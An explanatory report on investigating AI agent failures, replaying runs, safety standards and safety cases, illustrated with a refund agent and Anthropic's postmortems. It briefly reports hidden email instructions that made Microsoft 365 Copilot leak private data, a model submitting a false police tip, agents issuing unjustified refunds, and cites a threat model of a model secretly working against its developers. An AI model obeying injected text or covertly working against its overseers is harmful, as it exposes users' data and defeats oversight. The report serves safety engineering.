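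Investigators need a record of a failure because rerunning the task may not reproduce it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what developers should keep, most of which falls under four headings.

| Record | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Full transcript, including standing instructions, reasoning and actions | What information the model had at each step |
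| Every tool response, with the time and the tool's state | Whether the data caused the failure |
| Versions of the model, harness and tools | Whether an update caused the failure |
| Temperature, random seed and other settings | Whether the same random draw is possible again |

If an agent keeps notes between tasks, the record also needs to include every change to those notes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which proposes a way to report security incidents involving agents, recommends storing these changes so that nobody can tamper with them.

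Without such records, even a well-known failure can remain unexplained. In 2025, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. The right repair would depend on whether the model had misidentified the instructions as the user's own or had correctly identified them as someone else's and followed them anyway, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell which from public information.

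Complete records are expensive to store and often contain private information. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and they recommend a similar initial period, with longer storage for risky uses. But 30 days can be too short, since Philadelphia police learned of the false tip from Claude Haiku 4.5 almost 12 weeks after the model submitted it.

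*Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool for replaying agents' runs. The tool removes secrets and personal data before it stores a recording, which protects customers but may delete the information needed to explain a failure. If an agent confused two customers with similar names, a record without names would not show why.

### Playing back a run

One way to study a recorded run is to play it back without using the model at all. The harness starts from the same state, and whenever it calls the model or a tool, the replay program returns the recorded response. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives four conditions for this to be exact:

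1. The task, starting state, code and settings are the same.
2. The agent's own program always does the same thing when it gets the same input.
3. The recording includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run.
4. The replay program checks that each request matches the recorded one before it returns the recorded response.

Playback helps engineers find faults in the harness. They might discover, for instance, that the harness cut off an error message before the model could read it. But playback cannot show what the model would have done with the full message, because the recording contains no response to it.

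The engineer has to rerun the model to answer that question. The new run may differ for unrelated reasons unless the original run used deterministic inference and its settings were recorded.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as a faithful replay. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between matching the printed output, the changes to a database, and the hidden state that a later program will need. In its tests, many replays that failed a strict text comparison still had the right result in the database. A database match may be enough to confirm that a refund went to the wrong account, but not to continue the run from that point.

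### Running it again many times

When investigators cannot repeat a failure exactly, they can rerun the system many times with one thing changed, as Anthropic did after its cybersecurity incidents. Suppose a refund agent paid the wrong account after reading an email that mentioned two account numbers. An engineer restores the state recorded just before the decision, replaces the payment system with a simulation, and runs the agent from there 100 times. The agent chooses the wrong account in 12 of those runs. The engineer then removes the second account number, changes nothing else, and sees no failures in another 100 runs.

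If removing the number had made no difference, a clean result like this would occur only about three times in a million. With ten runs it would occur 28% of the time, so ten clean runs would prove little. An investigator who cannot reproduce a failure at all also has to be careful, because 100 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% by the 3/n formula, and the record may lack whatever triggered the failure.

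*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses repeated runs to find the step that caused a failure. The program keeps the recorded steps up to a chosen point, lets the agent decide again from there, and compares how often the failure occurs. Rerunning an early step also reruns every later step, any of which may go differently, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still clearly changes how often the failure occurs.

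In Shah's example, an agent looks up an order, decides on an unjustified refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Rerunning the second step often prevents the refund, but rerunning the later steps does not, so the second step was the cause. Shah tested this method only on small artificial cases with known causes. The usual alternative, asking a language model to read the transcript and identify the faulty step, is right only about 14% of the time on one benchmark.

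An investigation should continue after the faulty step is found. Dobbe, following Leveson, warns that people who look for a chain of causes tend to blame a technical fault or an operator and overlook the wider system. In the refund case, investigators should also ask why the agent was able to pay an account the customer had never used.

### Three faults that looked like one

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, shows how hard it can be to find the cause of an intermittent failure. In early August, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual feedback. It began investigating in late August and found three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

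| Fault | Began | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, and to up to 16% in the worst hour | Corrected from 4 September |
| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| A change exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates code for the chips | Late August | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared from the choices | Rolled back from 4 September |

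Users' reports contradicted each other, partly because the first fault affected users unevenly. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation usually went there too, so some people got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. At the initial rate of 0.8%, a tester who sent 100 separate requests would have had a 45% chance of missing the fault.

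The compiler bug was even harder to diagnose. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had enabled debugging tools.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change.

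The overall rate of bad answers combined the effects of all three faults. Splitting it by model, date and type of server would have separated them, which is one reason to record the server that handles each request. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and has said it will run them continuously on the systems its customers use.

Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway. That was sensible, because undoing a recent change often takes little effort and does not require proof that the change caused the problem. Keeping a copy of the faulty version is still worthwhile, because engineers need it to study the failure after the rollback.

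A similar puzzle arose in spring 2026, when users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes, made on different dates and affecting different users. One introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

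Another change was an instruction to keep replies short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers used a wider range of tests than before and removed lines from the agent's standing instructions to measure each line's effect. One test showed that the new instruction had reduced performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed it.

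## What safety standards and safety cases ask of a system that varies

A shop can decide how much risk to take with a refund agent, but the maker of an aircraft, a car or a medical device also has to convince a regulator that the product is safe, usually by following a published standard. Engineers wrote most of these standards for machines that should do the same thing every time.

### Do aviation rules forbid non-deterministic software?

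Many people believe that safety-critical standards require proof that the same inputs always give the same outputs, which would exclude most AI. AFuzion's *UAM Testing*, a page from an aviation consultancy, states this view and cites DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, as an example. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) also lists deterministic behaviour among DO-178C's requirements.

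EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes a framework of objectives, activities for meeting them, and evidence that they have been met. Regulators do ask for determinism, but they don't always mean identical outputs. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), guidance from the American regulator, defines determinism as the ability to produce a predictable outcome, repeatably and within a specific time. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, explains that the regulators took this definition from another aviation standard because multi-core processors cannot meet the one in DO-178C.

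A multi-core processor runs several programs at once, and they compete for the same memory and connections. One program's activity can delay another or change the order of its operations, much as other users' requests can change the order of additions in a language model. The FAA acknowledges that this can make software behave non-deterministically. It asks manufacturers to identify each way that programs could interfere with each other, choose a remedy and verify that it works.

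The effort depends on how much harm a failure could cause. The guidance covers only the three most critical of aviation's five levels, and manufacturers can sometimes skip the interference analysis at the least critical of these. Where part of a system may misbehave, they can add a "safety net" that works whatever the cause, like the operating envelopes described earlier. The guidance is not legally binding.

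### What EASA asks of machine learning

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning uses the stricter definition, that a deterministic system gives identical outputs for identical inputs. A trained network that recognises runways can meet this definition if its arithmetic is fixed, and so can a language model with deterministic inference. The harder problem is that engineers can't trace a network's outputs to written requirements the way they can with ordinary code, so EASA asks for other kinds of evidence.

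EASA asks for evidence that training is reproducible, though two training runs don't have to produce identical weights. It suggests choosing a type of model that changes little when the training data change slightly, and checking this by retraining on different samples of the data. It also suggests testing how the random numbers that training starts from affect the result.

For the finished model, EASA asks for stability, which it defines as

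‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x and x′ are two inputs, f(x) and f(x′) are the model's outputs, and δ and ε are small positive limits. For example, if two camera images differ by less than δ, the estimated positions of the runway must differ by less than ε. The manufacturer has to verify this throughout the operational design domain, the set of conditions the model is designed for. Engineers also set tolerances in advance for how much the outputs may change when they move the model from the training computers to the aircraft. EASA notes that existing guidance doesn't cover some features of GPUs, including "non-deterministic pipelining", and that regulators will have to write more guidance.

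These are demands for bounded variation, but the stability test would be hard to apply to a language model because someone would first have to define a distance between requests that reflects their meaning. Similarity of wording would not be enough, since adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence's text but reverses its meaning, while "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" share only one word and mean the same thing.

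In 2026 EASA proposed a new version of the paper that also covers reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. Neither version is binding. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary, describes the proposal's aim as "bounded and managed uncertainty", because nobody can check every possible input. It reports that the proposal would allow off-the-shelf language models, with strict limits on how critical their work could be.

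### Industrial equipment, cars and medical devices

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when a tank overheats. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a maximum failure rate. The last column of the table uses the 3/n formula to give the number of failure-free tests that would support the limit in the second column.

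| Level | Maximum chance of failing when needed | Maximum dangerous failures per hour in continuous use | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 30,000 |

Passing that many tests would not satisfy IEC 61508. Software failures come from the design, so the standard also prescribes more rigorous development methods at each higher level. Khlaaf points out that many of these methods, such as mathematical proof and automatic code analysis, don't yet work for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The standard allows a small failure rate but calls for evidence that AI developers can't easily supply.

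Standards for road vehicles focus on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, such as when a working camera fails to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. It requires manufacturers to look for unknown dangerous situations as well as test known ones. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles, and UL 4600 calls for a safety case for self-driving vehicles without prescribing the technology. None of the three has a general requirement that a system produce the same output whenever it receives the same input.

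For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly looks for evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled software recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and planning how to monitor the device in use. A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to authorise planned changes to a model in advance, along with the tests that each change must pass. This would be difficult for a manufacturer whose device relies on a hosted model, if the provider changes the model without notice.

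### AI law and guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions and make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by providing a backup.

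The article sets no minimum figures and doesn't mention determinism. It requires a consistent level of performance, so a system whose answers vary could presumably comply if its failure rate stayed low and steady. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. For aviation, EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

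The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for companies. A 2025 draft dealt with deliberate misuse of AI models. Its 2026 guidance on evaluating language models recommends reporting the uncertainty in test scores and distinguishing a model's score on one set of questions from how well it would do on similar questions. When NIST asked for advice on securing AI agents, its list of risks included harm from models that nobody had attacked or tampered with.

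### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The top-level claim, for example that a plant is safe to operate, rests on narrower claims about particular dangers. Evidence, such as a test record, supports these claims, and an argument explains why the evidence is relevant and sufficient.

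*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that standards implicitly have the same structure. Regulations supply the claims, and manufacturers produce the evidence by following the standard. The people who wrote the standard worked out the argument connecting the two, but they generally didn't record it. A new technology may have no such argument to rely on, so the developer has to write one.

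### A safety case for a refund agent

Suppose a shop wants an agent to decide 200 refund requests a day, or about 6,000 a month, without a clerk approving each one. The owner begins by listing the hazards:

- The payment system is about to pay a refund that nobody is owed.
- The agent has refused a refund that a customer is owed.
- The agent has access to one customer's details while it talks to another.

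Each hazard needs its own argument. For the first, the owner decides to accept losing up to £2,000 a month to unjustified refunds. The payment software blocks any refund above £100, so the shop can tolerate 20 unjustified refunds a month, or one in every 300 requests. The case then rests on three claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most one request in 300 leads to an unjustified refund | The test requests were a random sample of last year's | 4 failures in 3,000 runs |
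| The shop can't lose more than £100 on a refund or £5,000 in a day | The payment software enforces both limits, and the agent can't change them | Tests of the software and its permissions |
| Someone will notice a large rise in errors quickly | A clerk checks 50 random decisions a day, and two errors stop the agent | A trial with deliberate errors |

In the main test, the agent ran once on each of 3,000 different requests, with the same model, instructions and settings as in live use but a simulated payment system. It failed four times, a rate of 0.13%. For four failures, the 3 in the 3/n formula becomes about 9.2, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.31%, just below the tolerable 0.33%.

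The testers then ran each of the four failed requests another 100 times. Three failed only a few times, but the fourth, for an item bought with a gift voucher, failed 60 times. The owner can have ordinary software send voucher purchases to a clerk. This doesn't change the agent, so the testers don't need to repeat the main test.

A customer could also keep asking after a refusal. The main test covered only single attempts, so the payment software has to accept just one decision per order.

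The spending limits still apply if the test is misleading. But a loss of £5,000 every day would total £150,000 in a month, so the owner also needs the daily checks. If the agent suddenly began to get 10% of requests wrong, the clerk would have a 97% chance of finding at least two errors on the first day. If the error rate rose only to 1%, the clerk would take about 11 days on average to find that many in a single day, but the expected loss would be at most £200 a day. At the tolerable error rate, the checks would stop the agent unnecessarily about once every 80 days.

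A good safety case also sets out what would make it wrong. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, use a method called Assurance 2.0, which examines the case against a claim as well as the case for it. The refund argument would no longer hold if:

- the model, its instructions or its tools changed
- the shop changed its refund policy or began selling in another country
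- the number of requests rose well above 200 a day
- someone published a form of words that tricks the agent
- the clerk stopped checking carefully

If the provider of a hosted model changed it unannounced, the shop would depend on the spending limits and the clerk.

The argument also leaves out fairness between customers. Princeton University describes an airline agent that approves the same refund three times out of five and refuses it twice, and calls this a security weakness and a source of legal liability. A shop that cared about fairness would need to add inconsistent treatment to the list of hazards and run the same requests many times.

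Nothing in this case requires the agent to be deterministic.

### The criticism of frontier AI safety cases

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Feakins and colleagues argue that work on AI safety cases has adopted the term from safety engineering but left out much of the method.

Safety engineers describe a system and its surroundings, then list the hazards. They remove the hazards they can, make the others less likely or less harmful, and record who accepts the risk that remains. They start before anyone builds the system and continue until it goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues found that safety cases for frontier AI mostly concern one decision, whether to release a finished model.

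Passengers can trust an aircraft both because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its design and because it didn't crash in tests. A safety case for an AI model lacks most of this support if it rests mainly on the developer's failure to find problems.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposed safety case on hacking. The safety case claims that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and cites evidence for this, but gives no argument for why the evidence is enough.

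The criticism is strongest on the neglect of design decisions and weaker on hazards. Feakins and colleagues accept that AI researchers' "threat models" are roughly what engineers call hazardous events, and the work they criticise examines several of these, such as a model that secretly works against its developers. That work lacks a systematic search for other hazards and a clear rule for deciding which ones count.

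Such a rule is hard to write for a general-purpose system. One proposal covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much harm, and who should decide. Their worked example starts from two dangers familiar in AI research, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, so it shows how to organise an argument about known hazards but not how to find unknown ones.

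Measuring the risks is difficult too. Engineers combine the probability of a harm with its severity, but if the harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability seems to give an unlimited risk. Feakins and colleagues recommend a British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This avoids the problem of unlimited risk, but developers would still need some idea of how much each precaution reduces the risk, and Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for non-deterministic AI.

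Khlaaf argues that assessors must define where and how people will use a general-purpose model before they can assess it, and she proposes a separate risk assessment for each use. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular aircraft design under particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Her approach works well for the refund agent because its job is narrow enough for the owner to list the main hazards. But the same underlying model might also write code and answer medical questions, and each of those uses would need its own assessment.

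One solution would be for the developer to write a safety case for the model, which each customer could use in the safety case for its own system. Barrett and colleagues explore this using the example of a fictional robot manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They conclude that customers would benefit from such safety cases, but that frontier developers don't currently provide them.

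Barrett and colleagues also warn that a safety case written with AI can look coherent even when nobody in the company understands it. They would require the person who approves a system to show that they can explain the argument, predict what the system will do and challenge weak points. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them.

### Minimum reliability before deployment

Princeton University recommends that companies set minimum standards for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and require agents to meet them before leaving the test environment. The standards would be higher for an agent that handles customers' money than for an internal research assistant. Companies would repeat the tests regularly, because an update can make an agent less reliable even if its accuracy improves.

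The submission suggests that autonomous work in critical infrastructure will probably need reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, and reports that no current agent comes close. By the 3/n formula, a company would need between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure to demonstrate reliability in that range, and would have to repeat them after every update.

A limit on harmful failures in a particular use would be more informative than minimum scores for general properties such as consistency, and would resemble the levels in IEC 61508. Minimum scores would not be enough, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. Princeton University asks NIST for similar guidance that matches reliability requirements to settings such as healthcare and finance.

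The right limit also depends on the safeguards around the agent. The refund agent needs to avoid unjustified refunds on only about 99.7% of requests, because the payment software limits each loss to £100. An agent that made 10,000 power-grid decisions a day would still fail about once every ten days at 99.999% reliability. That would be acceptable only if other equipment could keep those failures from cutting off the supply.
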